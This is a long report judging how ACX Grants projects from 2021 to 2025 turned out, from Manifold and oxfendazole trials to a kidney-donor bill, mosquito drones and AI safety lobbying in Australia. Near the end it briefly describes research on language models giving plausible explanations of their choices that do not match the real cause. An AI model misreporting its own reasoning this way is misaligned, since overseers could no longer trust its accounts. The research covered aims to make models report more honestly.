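The comparison is a little unfair to grantees in slow fields such as drug development, but the 2022 scores would still have been little help to a donor deciding whom to support next.

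### Manifold and Valuebase

Manifold Markets received $20,000 to build a prediction market where anyone could post a question, however subjective, rule on the answer, and take a small share of the money traded. In the 2021 announcement, Alexander admitted that he had no idea how this would turn out and noted that users could build a reputation for fair rulings and then cheat everyone. The founders soon switched to play money, which made cheating much less profitable.

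The site had about 10,000 markets and 300 daily users in late 2022. By mid-2025, users had created more than 150,000 markets and made over 30 million trades. Besides Manifund, the founders had started a conference called Manifest, a San Francisco coworking space called Mox, and an AI coding company. They also built a dating site where users bet on which couples would suit each other. It produced a few relationships but didn't work on a large scale.

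Alexander doubted he could take full credit for this. The team had a test version online before it won the grant, so the site might well have existed without him. But $20,000 is a small sum for helping to start several organizations.

Manifold had struggled to find revenue by 2025, but its page *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* shows that the play-money site was still running on November 18, 2026. The page links to MNX, a real-money exchange that grew out of Manifold. Co-founder Stephen Grugett announced MNX in March 2026 through Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423*. Its traders can bet on AI benchmark results and the price of computing power, among other things. MNX was later hiring a trader, according to *Open Thread 430*. Mox was also still open in March 2026 and raising money for the year, Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 424*.

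Will Jarvis and Lars Doucet received $55,000 for a computer model of land values in two Pennsylvania counties. They wanted to make it easier to tax the value of land, which assessors must separate from the value of the buildings on it. Their project became a company, Valuebase, which had raised $14 million by 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Doucet left to campaign for land taxes. Jarvis stayed on as chief executive and still held that position in February 2026, according to a podcast description on Audible.

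Valuebase says in a sponsor profile on the website of IAAO, an association of property assessors, that more than 30 jurisdictions in the United States and Canada use it. In 2021, Alexander worried that the model could work perfectly and counties could still keep taxing property as before. Valuebase advertises accurate valuations and less manual work, which are useful to an assessor under any property tax. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that the original political aim is any closer.

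### Chickens and call centers

Legal Impact for Chickens used its $72,000 grant to start suing farms and food companies over animal cruelty. The group argued in its application that a successful case against a company that kills 100 million chickens a year might slightly improve the lives of about 80 million of them. By 2025 it had filed four lawsuits, including one against Costco executives and another against a major KFC supplier. It had also sponsored an undercover investigation of a large poultry company, which led to an inquiry by a sheriff's office. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, had recommended the group.

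Its clearest victories so far were over foie gras, made from duck or goose liver. One lawsuit stopped a butcher in Washington, DC, from selling it, and a letter alone persuaded a California caterer to drop it. The KFC supplier's case was on appeal, and the group did not report a result against Costco. The grant clearly launched a working organization, but the large benefit to chickens that had made the grant attractive had not yet appeared.

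Growth Teams received $75,000 for its plan to place experts in poor countries long-term. It began in Rwanda, where it worked with the government to develop call centers serving foreign customers. By its own account, this work had contributed to 2,000 formal jobs since 2022. The group has since expanded to Tanzania, Malawi and two Indian states, with support from Open Philanthropy and other foundations.

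The grant comes to less than $40 per job, but the Rwandan government, the employers and other donors also contributed, and some of the call centers might have opened anyway. Nobody has published an estimate of how many jobs would not exist without Growth Teams.

### Oxfendazole in 2026

The round's largest grant went to the Oxfendazole Development Group. Oxfendazole is already used to deworm animals and might one day replace albendazole and mebendazole, the standard deworming drugs for people. In 2025 the group reported that it had finished several safety studies, including toxicity tests in animals. It also said it was collaborating on three mid-stage trials under way in Peru, funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

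Registry records show that only one of the three trials had begun. Tundra Space's *A Safety and Efficacy Study of Different Doses of Oxfendazole*, a copy of one record, lists a whipworm trial that started in September 2024 and plans to enroll 249 adults. Tundra Space's *One and Two Doses of Oxfendazole Versus a Schedule of Two Doses* lists a liver fluke trial that was not yet recruiting in May 2026 and was due to start that August. Tundra Space's *Oxfendazole in Mild Parenchymal Brain Cysticercosis* lists a trial against tapeworm larvae in the brain. In May 2026, that trial was planned to start on December 1 and expected to finish in late 2030.

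A different team published the first results for oxfendazole against whipworm in October 2026. *Efficacy and safety of oxfendazole in adults with Trichuris spp. infection* (Schnoz, Jeanguenat and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of three doses of the drug and a placebo in 127 adults in Tanzania, who were checked for worm eggs 18 days after treatment.

| Treatment | Participants cured |
|---|---|
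| Placebo | 20% |
| 400 mg once | 31% |
| 800 mg once | 35% |
| 800 mg on each of three days | 76% |

Earlier studies found that albendazole cured only about 31% of whipworm infections and mebendazole 42%. A single dose of oxfendazole greatly reduced the number of eggs but did not cure more infections than those drugs had. This makes it less promising for mass deworming, where a single dose is far easier to give. The three-day course worked much better, and Schnoz and colleagues suggest using it for selected patients. The trial was small and did not compare oxfendazole directly with the older drugs. The whipworm trial in Peru does compare it with albendazole, but its results were not yet out.

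It is also unclear how much the ACX grant mattered. The nonprofit DNDi, which develops drugs for neglected diseases, had separately identified oxfendazole as a possible treatment for river blindness. It developed a tablet for people and began safety trials in 2020, a year before Alexander's grant. DNDi and its partners have since started trials of the drug against several other worms in Africa and India. Human testing would therefore have continued without the ACX money, though perhaps not for the same diseases or on the same schedule.

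### The disappointments

RaDVaC was the most expensive disappointment. When it received $100,000, it had designed a nasal COVID vaccine that about 50 people, mostly scientists and amateur biologists, had given themselves. There were no firm data on whether the vaccine worked, and the group had no approval to sell it. Alexander hoped RaDVaC could make vaccines more widely available and would be ready to act quickly in a much worse pandemic.

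In 2022 the group published new designs against the Omicron variant, tested vaccines in animals and rated itself a 6. By 2025 its website showed nothing newer than 2022. Members of its private online group said they were still working on projects such as a "vaccine factory in a tube", but several had moved to AI safety. Alexander concluded that the group had made an interesting vaccine but never overcame the regulatory and practical obstacles to distributing it. He thought he should have predicted this before funding the group.

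Kraus returned his $40,000. He had planned to compare ways of measuring how much weight the brain gives its own predictions, but found that this would take more work than Alexander could realistically fund. Alexander appreciated his honesty. The donors got their money back, but another applicant could have used it in the meantime.

Seeds of Science, a journal of unconventional papers that a community of readers reviewed by voting and commenting, received a $6,000 grant. It published about two dozen articles of very uneven quality in 2023 and 2024 and closed in 2025. Alexander said he had expected roughly this outcome and had taken the chance because it was cheap.

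The forecasting wiki, which cost $5,000, had an active community in 2022, even though its founder, Nikos Bosse, had turned to other projects. It was still online in 2025 but had little activity. Two other small forecasting projects also lost momentum as people left for other work. Nuño Sempere's search engine for forecasts lost its developer to other forecasting work, and by 2025 Sempere found it costly to maintain and suggested that a newer service might be better. Nathan Young, who had $5,000 to write forecasting questions, set the work aside with Alexander's approval after winning much larger grants. Alexander spent a total of $40,000 on these three projects and Manifold, the only one of the four that grew.

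### The Seattle vote

The $10,000 campaign for approval voting in Seattle is the hardest project to score. The table lists it as delivered because its measure reached the ballot, although the city council's rival proposal won. The campaign failed if the goal was for Seattle to adopt approval voting, but it could be called a success if the goal was to replace the old system with any alternative, since the council added its proposal only after the original had qualified.

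Alexander seems to have been undecided. He left the question open at first, but later in the same Astral Codex Ten post he listed the ranked-ballot measure among his grantees' accomplishments, although the grantee had campaigned for something else.

It is also unclear whether the new system will be an improvement. Seattle holds a primary in which all candidates appear on one ballot and the top two advance to the general election. The campaigners found it hard to guess how ranked ballots would change the primary, or even what to measure. They suggested looking at the general election of November 2027. Unusually close races might mean the primary had chosen two strong candidates, and lopsided ones might mean it had not. But a race can be close for many other reasons, and one election will include only a handful of races.

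## The 2024 ACX grants after one year, and early signs from 2025

The June 2025 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten also covers the 33 projects that Alexander funded directly in early 2024, but not the proposals that Manifund offered to investors that year. The table sorts the 33 projects into the same categories as before and takes its grant amounts from the 2024 announcement.

| Category | Projects | Grant money | Which projects |
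|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered as proposed | 16 | $657,000 | Battery recycling in Nigeria; Tarbell journalism fellowship; germ-killing lamps; Innovate Animal Ag; group-pledge website; Good Ancestors; African School of Economics; HealthLearn; biology videos; AI safety workshop; Apart Research; fertility clinic rankings; fish welfare in Türkiye; land tax advocacy; tardigrade genes; software for farm aid |
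| Changed course and delivered something else | 2 | $37,000 | Forecasting for EU officials; flu vaccines |
| Still in progress | 9 | $427,500 | Kidney donation bill; mosquito drones; salt reduction; land reform; smartphone pupil exam; brain waves and learning; viruses that kill bacteria; artificial kidney; genetic predictor of intelligence |
| Stopped or failed | 2 | $75,000 | Far Out Initiative; single-cell imaging |
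| No public information | 4 | $112,500 | Pandemic team at the FDA; primer on political change; runaway law; C's political career |

Only four teams sent no update. Two of them, Tarbell and Apart Research, work on AI and were still active, according to their websites. Alexander found no trace of the other two, the primer and the campaign against the runaway law, which had received just $2,500 between them. Most of the money in the last row went to 1DaySooner, which received $100,000 to push for a pandemic response team at the FDA, the US drug regulator. It asked him not to discuss its progress, and he implied that it was having a hard time. The single-cell imaging team couldn't accept its grant and returned the $25,000.

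Advocacy is the hardest work to classify. In the table, general advocacy counts as delivered if the campaigners did the work, but a campaign for a particular law or government order counts as in progress until officials adopt it. The land tax group is therefore in the first row and the kidney bill in the third.

A strict count would leave 11 projects in the first row, removing five. Alexander couldn't find the specific Tarbell program he had paid for, and the African School of Economics had opened a research center, but the grant was meant to help build a campus. The pledge website still had no steady use, the farm software was a first version, and the man whose salary the land tax grant was supposed to cover had stepped aside. A generous count would reach 18 by adding the forecasting workshops for EU officials and the genetic predictor, which its makers thought could explain 12% of the variation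 in intelligence.

### One year against three

Both cohorts had a success rate of about 48% (16 of 33 and 19 of 40), although the 2024 grantees had had only about 16 months, compared with three and a half years for the 2021 grantees. More of the 2024 projects were unfinished, and some of those will presumably deliver later.

Time can also make a cohort look worse. Some of the 2024 successes may fade, as the forecasting wiki and Seeds of Science did. Grantees from older cohorts are also less likely to answer. In 2025, 13 of the 40 entries for the first cohort had no update. Because these effects bias the comparison in different directions, no simple correction would make the two percentages comparable.

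The 2024 cohort's first year is hard to compare with the first cohort's. The 2022 follow-up, done when the first cohort was about a year old, relied on self-ratings, which the 2025 updates don't include. The first cohort also spent that year in an unusual boom in effective altruist funding.

### Chicks, newborns and fish

Innovate Animal Ag received $100,000 to bring new animal welfare technology to farms. Egg producers have no use for male chicks and kill about 6 billion of them a year worldwide, usually by grinding them up soon after they hatch. Machines that identify a chick's sex inside the egg let producers discard the male eggs instead.

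The first machine started work at the end of 2024, and by 2025 the first American egg producer had announced in the *New York Times* that it was adopting the technology. Anyone can check both events. Innovate Animal Ag also cited outside evaluations estimating that the group had brought American adoption forward by more than seven years, which would spare over 2 billion chicks. Outside estimates are better than the grantee's own, but nobody can observe when producers would have bought the machines without the group.

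The 2 billion figure also assumes that the whole industry switches. If only a tenth did, the figure would be about 200 million, which is still a lot of chicks for the money. Alexander called the larger figure plausible. He counted chicks that would never hatch as saved, and acknowledged that some readers might disagree. Open Philanthropy was already funding the group, so ACX donors can claim only part of the credit.

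HealthLearn received a much smaller grant, $25,000, to train health workers in poor countries online. It reported that more than 11,000 workers in Nigeria had completed its course on basic newborn care. It said the grant had helped it get government approvals and pay for an evaluation, which found that birth attendants gave better care after taking the course. HealthLearn put the results into its own model and concluded that the program was 24 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people.

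The enrollment figure needs the fewest assumptions of these claims. The evaluation measured what attendants did, not how many babies survived, so the figure for lives saved depends on the model's estimate of how many deaths better care prevents. Alexander put the lives saved at between a few dozen and a few hundred. If the true number were 110, that would be one life for every 100 people trained, and detecting the difference in survival directly would require a very large study of births.

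Çağrı Mutaf, whose team had already won better conditions for 40 million of Türkiye's 680 million farmed fish, received a $15,000 grant to seek similar guarantees from more companies. Two seafood companies and two hotel groups have since signed and published commitments that require producers to certify their farms and meet standards for crowding and slaughter. Another large producer, Kılıç, set a limit of 10 kilograms of fish per cubic meter of water in a published report and confirmed that it stunned fish electrically before killing them.

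Mutaf's team said its largest commitment alone affected more than 30 million fish, and that it helped 100 fish for every dollar spent. Dividing 30 million fish by the $15,000 grant gives 2,000 per dollar, so the team was evidently counting other costs too, or taking only part of the credit. Astral Codex Ten lists better conditions for 30 million fish among the things its grantees have already accomplished. The evidence is mostly companies' promises and self-reports, and the fish benefit only if the farms comply.

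### The kidney bill

Elaine Perlman received $50,000 in 2024 and another $94,000 in 2025 to lobby for the End Kidney Deaths Act. In a ten-year trial, the bill would give people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. Perlman's campaign estimates that the trial could produce up to 100,000 extra transplants. The credits for that many donors would cost about $5 billion. The campaign expected the bill to save taxpayers up to $37 billion overall, mainly because a transplant is cheaper than years of dialysis. The 2025 announcement on Astral Codex Ten gives the saving as $50 billion a year, which is so much higher that it may be a mistake.

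In June 2025, Alexander reported that prediction markets gave the bill a 45% chance of passing, but warned that few people were trading in them. Later that year he put the chance that it would pass in 2025 at 25% and said he was more optimistic about 2026 and 2027. The two percentages may have different deadlines, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that traders lost confidence.

The bill did not pass in 2025. The American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026) shows no action by September 1, 2026, beyond the bill's referral to two House committees in April 2025. The bill had 47 cosponsors from both parties, up from 29 when Perlman won her second grant. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

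A different bill for kidney donors has done better. The PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with an inherited kidney disease, announced on December 3 that the Senate had passed the Living Donor Protection Act without opposition. That bill deals with donors' insurance and medical leave, not the tax credit that Perlman is lobbying for.

### The mosquito drones

Alex Toussaint's $20,000 project was to build a drone that would find mosquitoes by sonar and shred them with its propellers. He claimed that in theory a $300 drone could clear a city block in ten minutes. In his 2025 update, he reported that a cheap sonar could detect and track a mosquito's wings from more than three meters away, and that his software could already steer a drone into mosquitoes in a simulation. His project had the clearest deadline, as he expected to kill real mosquitoes by June 2025. By his own rough calculation,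 the drones would be more cost-effective than bed nets in cities.

The drone made its first kill, a moth, in July 2026, more than a year late. Popular Science's *Mosquito-killing drone blasts bloodsuckers to bits* describes a video in which Toussaint releases the moth into a small white room and the drone chases it for a few seconds before ramming it. There appear to be no reports of the drone killing a mosquito since then.

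The drone also relied on external equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous micro-drone achieves first air-to-air insect kill* reports that the system used a base station with 380 microphones and that a PC sent the drone its commands. Cameras outside the drone tracked its position, according to IT之家's *约40克：法国灭蚊无人机新进展，成功击杀飞虫* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Gizmodo article. Toussaint's company, Tornyol, said later versions would do the sensing and computing on board.

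The startup incubator Y Combinator backs Tornyol, which is taking refundable $100 deposits. TechRadar's *A mosquito-hunting killer drone is available for preorder* gives a price of $1,100, or $50 a month, and a planned American launch in 2027. Popular Science reports that the drone flies for three minutes and then needs up to half an hour to recharge, so a single drone could be in the air as little as 9% of the time. That may be enough for a garden, but it is far short of clearing a city block in ten minutes. The first customers will be American households, while most people who die of malaria live in much poorer countries.

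### The Far Out Initiative

Marcin Kowrygo's team won $50,000 to study a Scottish woman who seems unable to suffer, physically or mentally, because of a rare mutation. The team wanted to develop drugs or gene therapies with the same effect. It hoped to offer them as painkillers, use them in farm animals, and perhaps eventually end suffering altogether. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 316* that this grant attracted more attention, favorable or hostile, than any other in the round.

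By 2025 the team had given up its original fast route to a therapy. Kowrygo, the philosopher David Pearce and several others had left in December 2024 after internal disagreements. Some team members still thought the grant had been worthwhile, saying that the early research had ruled out some dead ends and the project had drawn talented people to the subject. They also mentioned other developments they couldn't disclose. An outsider can't confirm much of this. The table lists the project as stopped because there was no therapy and the people Alexander had backed had left, though they planned to continue the work elsewhere.

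### The rest of the cohort

Some small grants paid for a surprising amount of work. John Lohier and Hugo Smith, two economics students in Chicago, received $13,000 to study how Nigerians recycle lead batteries, a major source of lead poisoning. They did the fieldwork, published their findings and shared them with Nigerian regulators. They were also preparing two more studies with local universities and helping to start a charity, though none of this had yet reduced anyone's exposure to lead.

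The research center at the African School of Economics in Zanzibar, which received $100,000, trained 38 people, including several mayors, in urban development in its first year. It also raised money to help 15 African cities plan for growth. The land tax group, which received the same amount, came closer than most to changing the law. Maryland's senate passed a bill allowing Baltimore to tax land separately near railway lines, where half the city's land value is, but the legislative session ended before the bill could become law.

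Samuel Celarek's team used its $20,000 grant to build a website that ranks American fertility clinics. The team calculated that choosing a clinic in the top tenth could raise an average patient's chance of having a child by 43%. The model adjusts for patients' age and type of infertility, but a clinic with few patients can rank near the top by luck, so the real advantage may be smaller.

The laboratory grants produced more intermediate results. Tugrul Irmak, who has severe kidney failure, tested coatings for the filter of an artificial kidney and found that they let through only about a tenth as much fluid as an uncoated membrane, too little for an implant. Joshua Morgan's lab put genes from tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme conditions, into human cells, but hadn't yet established whether this made the cells tougher. A researcher in Nigeria had isolated 34 viruses that attack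 a common bacterium, a first step toward treating infected wounds.

Duncan Purvis received $30,000 to persuade the World Health Organization to add a potential pandemic strain to seasonal flu vaccines. After attending its meetings, he decided this was not feasible, partly because officials feared it would make people more hesitant about vaccines. He used most of the money to model how much such a vaccine would help in a pandemic. Like Kraus in the first cohort, he reported plainly that his original plan had not worked.

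Blueprint Biosecurity received a 2024 grant of $25,000 to test whether ordinary filters could remove the ozone that germ-killing ultraviolet lamps produce. The filters worked, according to a preprint that was under review in 2025. Later that year, Alexander cited the reassuring results when he made a grant to help Gurevich's company manufacture the lamps.

### The 2025 grants

Alexander published both of his follow-ups before the 2025 round, so there is no comparable follow-up on its 42 projects. Manifund's page for the round describes the program but gives no results. Alexander gathered the last set of updates while he was considering a new round, so the next set may come with the next call for applications.

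The kidney campaign offers the best early evidence because outsiders keep the records. Its bill has gained 18 more cosponsors in Congress, and BillTrack50's *HI HR22* (2026) records a Hawaii resolution, adopted on April 1, 2026, urging Congress to pass it. Neither development shows how much the second grant contributed, since the campaign was already gaining support before the money arrived.

Most of the other impressive figures in the 2025 announcement describe what grantees had achieved before they were funded. For example, Project Donor helps would-be organ donors whom hospitals have turned away lose weight or stop smoking so they can reapply. It had reported more than 100 donations when it won its $100,000 grant. It estimated that it might be saving a life for as little as $2,500, half of GiveWell's figure for bed nets. At that rate, the grant would save about 40 people.

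A few of the grants should be fairly easy to judge. Englund's $50,000 is meant to pay for checking 20,000 papers for made-up data. If irregularities are as common as in his first batch, which may not have been typical, he will find them in about 1,100. Ben Engebreth's $6,000 pays for computing time to search telescope data for asteroids, and astronomers will be able to confirm any he finds. Micaella Rogers and Tom Daniels have $50,000 to advise the Philippine government on a refundable deposit for car batteries, and it will be clear whether the government introduces one.

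## AI safety projects in the ACX rounds

The Long-Term Future Fund offered in 2021 to pay for every good AI proposal Alexander received, which kept most AI projects off his own list, as he recalled on Astral Codex Ten. Someone else then offered to fund the ones the Fund turned down. Alexander accepted, reasoning that if a poverty project and an AI project were equally good, he should fund the poverty project and let the Fund pay for the AI one. The arrangement also covered proposals about the effective altruist community and the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI.

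The published list is therefore a poor guide to how many AI projects the call found. Two of the Fund's managers, Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal, took over the evaluation with their colleagues. They had not finished when Alexander announced his own winners on Astral Codex Ten, and the announcement doesn't give the number of applications he forwarded. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) report that the Fund accepted about 37% of its applications between January 2022 and April 2023. If Alexander forwarded 60 applications, about 22 would have received money at that rate, more than half as many projects as he funded himself.

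These grants are hard to trace. Alexander published his announcement at the end of December 2021, so the Fund probably made its decisions in January 2022 or later. Its report lists six grants for that month, worth about $160,000 in total. All six were for work or study related to AI, such as research on how machines could learn human values and software to help alignment researchers. Any of them could have come through Alexander, but the entries give only a name or "Anonymous", a purpose and an amount. Another 52 grantees over the whole period asked the Fund not to publish anything about them.

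The Fund sometimes recorded where an applicant came from. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, credits a sister fund with referring one grant for AI safety infrastructure. Without a similar note for the ACX applicants, outsiders can't identify the referred projects or find out how they did.

One project, Manifold, certainly received money from both programs, though it had nothing to do with AI. In February 2022 the Fund gave its founders $200,000, ten times what Alexander had given them a few weeks earlier. The Fund didn't mention his grant in its published reasons.

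### The grants Alexander made himself

By 2024 Alexander no longer had an offer like the Fund's, and he still didn't want to judge AI research. In that year's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, he said he had turned down several alignment proposals that he couldn't fully evaluate, and he suggested that those applicants try a grant program run by OpenAI. He made exceptions for a workshop his evaluators liked and a group that trains researchers, but said he would stick to his rule against AI alignment projects from then on.

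The table lists the seven grants from the first two rounds that dealt at least partly with AI safety. An anonymous donor paid for De Leo's grant and did not disclose the amount.

| Project | Round | Amount | Purpose | Situation in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews for a future professor | 2021 | $5,000 | Compete for computer science posts at top universities | Leads AI safety research at a good university |
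| Luca De Leo | 2021 | – | Get started in AI safety research | Runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires |
| Lobbying in Australia | 2021 | $90,000 | Pay for a year of a political operative's time | Had grown into Good Ancestors |
| Good Ancestors | 2024 | $65,000 | Continue the Australian work | Had testified to the Senate about AI |
| Tarbell Voices | 2024 | $32,000 | Help new journalists cover AI | The wider fellowship had trained seven people |
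| Conceptual Boundaries Workshop | 2024 | $40,000 | Pay for further research by participants | The workshop had taken place |
| Apart Research | 2024 | $59,000 | Train AI safety researchers | Active but short of money |

All seven AI safety projects count as delivered in this report's earlier tables, compared with about 48% of each full cohort. Most of them promised an activity, such as a round of interviews or a year of lobbying, which is much easier to deliver than a working drug or a robot, and none of the seven grantees had to get an experiment to work. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean the AI projects were better chosen.

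The future professor was a PhD student who was ready to apply for jobs but wanted help with travel costs and lost income that the universities wouldn't cover. Movement builders had told Alexander how valuable it is to have members in top academic posts, and he thought this was a surprisingly cheap chance to place one. Within a year the student had an offer from a top school.

It is unclear how much the $5,000 contributed, since a candidate good enough to get such an offer might have got it anyway. If the grant raised his chances by ten percentage points, the donors paid the equivalent of $50,000 for one additional professor working on AI safety, and if it raised them by one point, they paid $500,000. The student's success is not evidence for either figure, though even $500,000 might be reasonable for a professor who could work for 30 years and train dozens of students.

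De Leo was more certain about his own case, saying in the 2022 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten that he was 90% sure that filling in the application form was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do". By then he had an internship at an organization that helps start AI charities, and he was working remotely from Argentina while looking for advice on getting a US visa. A grant more plausibly makes the difference for someone who needs a first opportunity than for a candidate whom universities are already interviewing, though the only evidence of what De Leo would have done otherwise is his own account.

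The three programs for journalists and researchers are harder to judge because each had other funding. Tarbell is a fellowship for early-career journalists. By June 2025 it had finished its first class and was working on its second. Alexander couldn't find the Voices program. If Tarbell spent his $32,000 on its ordinary fellowship instead, the grant helped pay to train seven journalists and perhaps some of their successors. The follow-up doesn't describe what the fellows published.

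Apart Research runs short research sprints and longer fellowships, according to Manifund's profile page *Oliver Habryka*. Apart published figures on its own impact, and Alexander pointed readers to them without comment. He added that the group seemed to need money urgently. For a program that trains researchers, the useful figure would be the number of participants who went on to do good safety work they wouldn't have done otherwise. Sprint attendance is easier to count but much less informative.

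The workshop's place among the successes is doubtful. It brought together people who hoped that ideas about the boundary between an agent and its surroundings could help make AI safe. The event already had enough money when Alexander made his grant. Its organizers, Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono, planned to pass his $40,000 on to participants with promising ideas. Alexander liked this plan because he wouldn't have to choose among the ideas himself. In 2025 he reported only that the workshop had been completed successfully and linked to an account of it. This confirms that the workshop took place, but not what became of the $40,000. On a strict reading, the grant belongs under "no public information", which would lower the strict count for the 2024 cohort from 11 to 10.

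### Grantees who moved into AI safety

Other grantees came to AI safety from unrelated projects. The largest of these grants, $100,000, went to Michael Sklar for drug-trial software. His company, Confirm Solutions, left that field after GPT-4, renamed itself Confirm Labs, and turned to AI safety, working on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers). Sklar and a colleague then worked at Anthropic on a paper about the internal circuits of language models. By mid-2025 he had returned to doing research in the open.

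The political candidate whom Alexander identified only as S received $10,000, lost the election, and later joined what Alexander called a well-regarded AI policy think tank. Several members of the vaccine group RaDVaC also moved into the field.

A few grantees took on some AI safety work without changing careers. In 2022 the Stanford biosecurity center had a research assistant writing about how AI tools for designing proteins might be used to make toxins. By 2025 the group-pledge website from the 2024 round was helping an AI safety organization run petitions and events.

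It is unclear whether donors should count a grantee's move into AI safety research as a success of the original grant. Alexander joked on Astral Codex Ten that his program "(almost) always approves of pivoting to AI safety research", but he also wondered what might have become of the drug-trial project.

There is a good case for counting Sklar's. A small grant to a new team partly pays for the time its members need to learn to work together. Sklar's group had strong statisticians and programmers, who applied their skills to a problem that many of the program's donors probably considered more important. Staying with drug trials might also have achieved little, since Sklar thought AI was on course to take over that kind of software work by 2030. Investors regularly back founders whose first product fails and whose second succeeds, and they still count the profits as a return on their original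 investment.

One argument against counting the grant as a success is that the donors gave $100,000 to make drug trials faster and easier to approve, and patients haven't yet benefited. GPT-4 was also an obvious reason for the move to AI. It led many technical people to work in the field, and Sklar might have joined them from a university or a drug company without the grant. The FTX Future Fund had supported his team too, so Alexander's donors could claim only part of the credit for keeping it together.

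S's case is even weaker. S may have learned things from running for office that a think tank values, or the think tank might have hired S anyway. Alexander gives no evidence either way. If a lost election counts as a success because the candidate later found a good job in a cause the funder supports, it is hard to see what would have counted as a failure.

What the funder said beforehand can help settle such cases. Linchuan Zhang evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Manifold and gave two main reasons for it in the report by Bergal and colleagues. He wanted three very good engineers to work on effective altruist projects, and he thought the movement lacked strong software teams. Neither reason depended on play-money prediction markets, so Zhang could fairly have called the grant a success if Manifold's founders had closed the site and built something else useful. By June 2023 he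 was less sure what the grant had been worth, partly because the collapse of FTX had increased the value of $200,000 to other projects.

Alexander's 2021 announcement, however, described Sklar's grant as funding for software that FDA statisticians could use to understand a trial's design quickly. By that standard, the later AI work is a welcome side effect, and the grant belongs under "changed course and delivered something else." But for the future professor and De Leo, an AI safety career was the whole purpose of the grant.

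### Good Ancestors and the Australian government

Good Ancestors is the AI safety grantee Alexander has praised most, and the only one he has funded in all three rounds, for a total of $220,000. It began with Nathan Ashby, a commenter on Alexander's blog and an experienced Australian political operative who knew several federal politicians personally. In 2021 Alexander gave Ashby $90,000 for a year of his time, and admitted that he did not yet know what to do with him.

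By late 2022 Ashby had founded the Institute for Effective Policy with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings. They were trying to amend a bill on a $4.5 billion disaster fund so that some of the money could go toward longer-term risks. The government had also invited them to a national summit on resilience. When Ashby recommended his colleague Greg Sadler for the next grant, Alexander credited the team with influencing policy on pandemics, tax deductions for charities and AI safety. Sadler ran Good Ancestors, which focused on AI.

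In its 2025 update, Sadler's group said it had testified on AI safety to the Australian Senate, where Google, Microsoft and Facebook also appeared, and that it was the only nonprofit to give evidence in person. It had also discussed cybersecurity, biosecurity, consumer law and automated decisions with the government, and was preparing to tell voters where each party stood on AI safety.

In June 2025 Alexander wrote, in a list of his grantees' intermediate results, that the group had made the Australian government take the risk of an AI catastrophe more seriously, "estimated from 50th percentile to 60th percentile outcome". He thought this work alone went a substantial way toward paying back the cost of all ACX Grants. By then the grants had cost about $3 million, and the group had received $155,000. If "substantial" means half, the group would have had to do about ten dollars' worth of good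 for each dollar it received.

The percentile claim means that if 100 ways Australian policy could have turned out were ranked by how seriously the government took the danger, the group moved the result from the middle to ahead of 60 of them. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, this is a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results are spread. A shift of that size in height would make an average man a little less than two centimeters taller.

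The claimed change in the government is modest, but it would be a large achievement for a group this size. The claim is almost impossible to check, because nobody can see the other 99 outcomes or tell which one Australia would have had without Sadler's team. Alexander doesn't explain who made the estimate or how. The number is best read as "somewhat better than I'd have expected". Even if it is right, it measures the government's attitude toward AI, which may not lead to anything that makes AI safer.

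The evidence for the group's activities is much better. Parliament records who testifies at its inquiries, so outsiders can check the Senate appearance. That appearance shows that the group had access to lawmakers, and perhaps that a committee wanted to hear from someone other than the technology companies, but not that any senator changed position.

Alexander also credited the group with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organizations concerned with catastrophic risks, and possibly with extending tax deductions to some effective altruist causes. He doesn't name the declaration, but if he meant the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 27 other countries and the European Union also signed it. Australia usually joins its allies in such statements and would probably have signed without any lobbying. The tax change would be better evidence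 of the group's influence if it could be traced to the group's proposal, because fewer people were asking for it.

Alexander raised some of these doubts himself, noting that lobbyists are good at making their work sound successful and that politicians like to make visitors feel heard. He had also talked to grantmakers who worried that another lobbying organization that looked excellent was doing net harm by taking attention away from more effective groups.

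Still, his reasons for funding work in Australia don't depend on the percentile estimate. He argued that medium-sized countries have votes in the bodies that set international standards, and that companies usually follow moderate rules in any large market. He also pointed out that government budgets are huge compared with what charities spend on AI safety. A national AI safety institute in Australia would expand the field significantly.

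Good Ancestors had expected to spend 2025 working on a likely Australian AI Act, but Australia had no such act by the end of that year. In November 2025 the government announced that it would open an AI safety institute in early 2026. The next month it published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws.

The institute is the kind of result Alexander had hoped for, but Britain, the United States and Japan had already created similar bodies, so Australian officials had models to follow and other reasons to act. To show that Good Ancestors made a difference, someone would need evidence such as a proposal from the group that later appeared in a government document, or officials' accounts of what had persuaded them. Comparing Australia with a similar country that had no such lobbyists would also help, though one comparison can't prove much.

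Sadler won another $65,000 in October 2025, before either announcement. By then Alexander was calling the group one of Australia's most influential AI safety organizations. He also saw Australia as a base for reaching small Pacific island nations, which have little AI industry but together hold many votes in international bodies that give each country one vote.

### The AI grants of 2025

Alexander relaxed his rule against AI projects in 2025, when he had three evaluators for them. Besides Good Ancestors, that year's Astral Codex Ten list includes $100,000 for four projects on how AI systems behave or how governments should prepare for them. Two involve the kind of technical research he had previously avoided.

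Adam Morris received $15,000 to train language models to report honestly on how they make decisions. A model can easily produce a plausible explanation of a choice, but the explanation may have little to do with its actual cause. Morris and his collaborators had found some signs that models can explain their choices more accurately. When they gave a model extra training that changed how much it valued different goods, it could sometimes describe the change.

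This kind of experiment is useful because the researchers know what they altered. Suppose they train a model to give an apartment's size twice as much weight as its location, and then ask it what matters most when it chooses an apartment. They can compare its answer with the preference they trained into it, which they couldn't do with a preference the model had picked up from its original training data.

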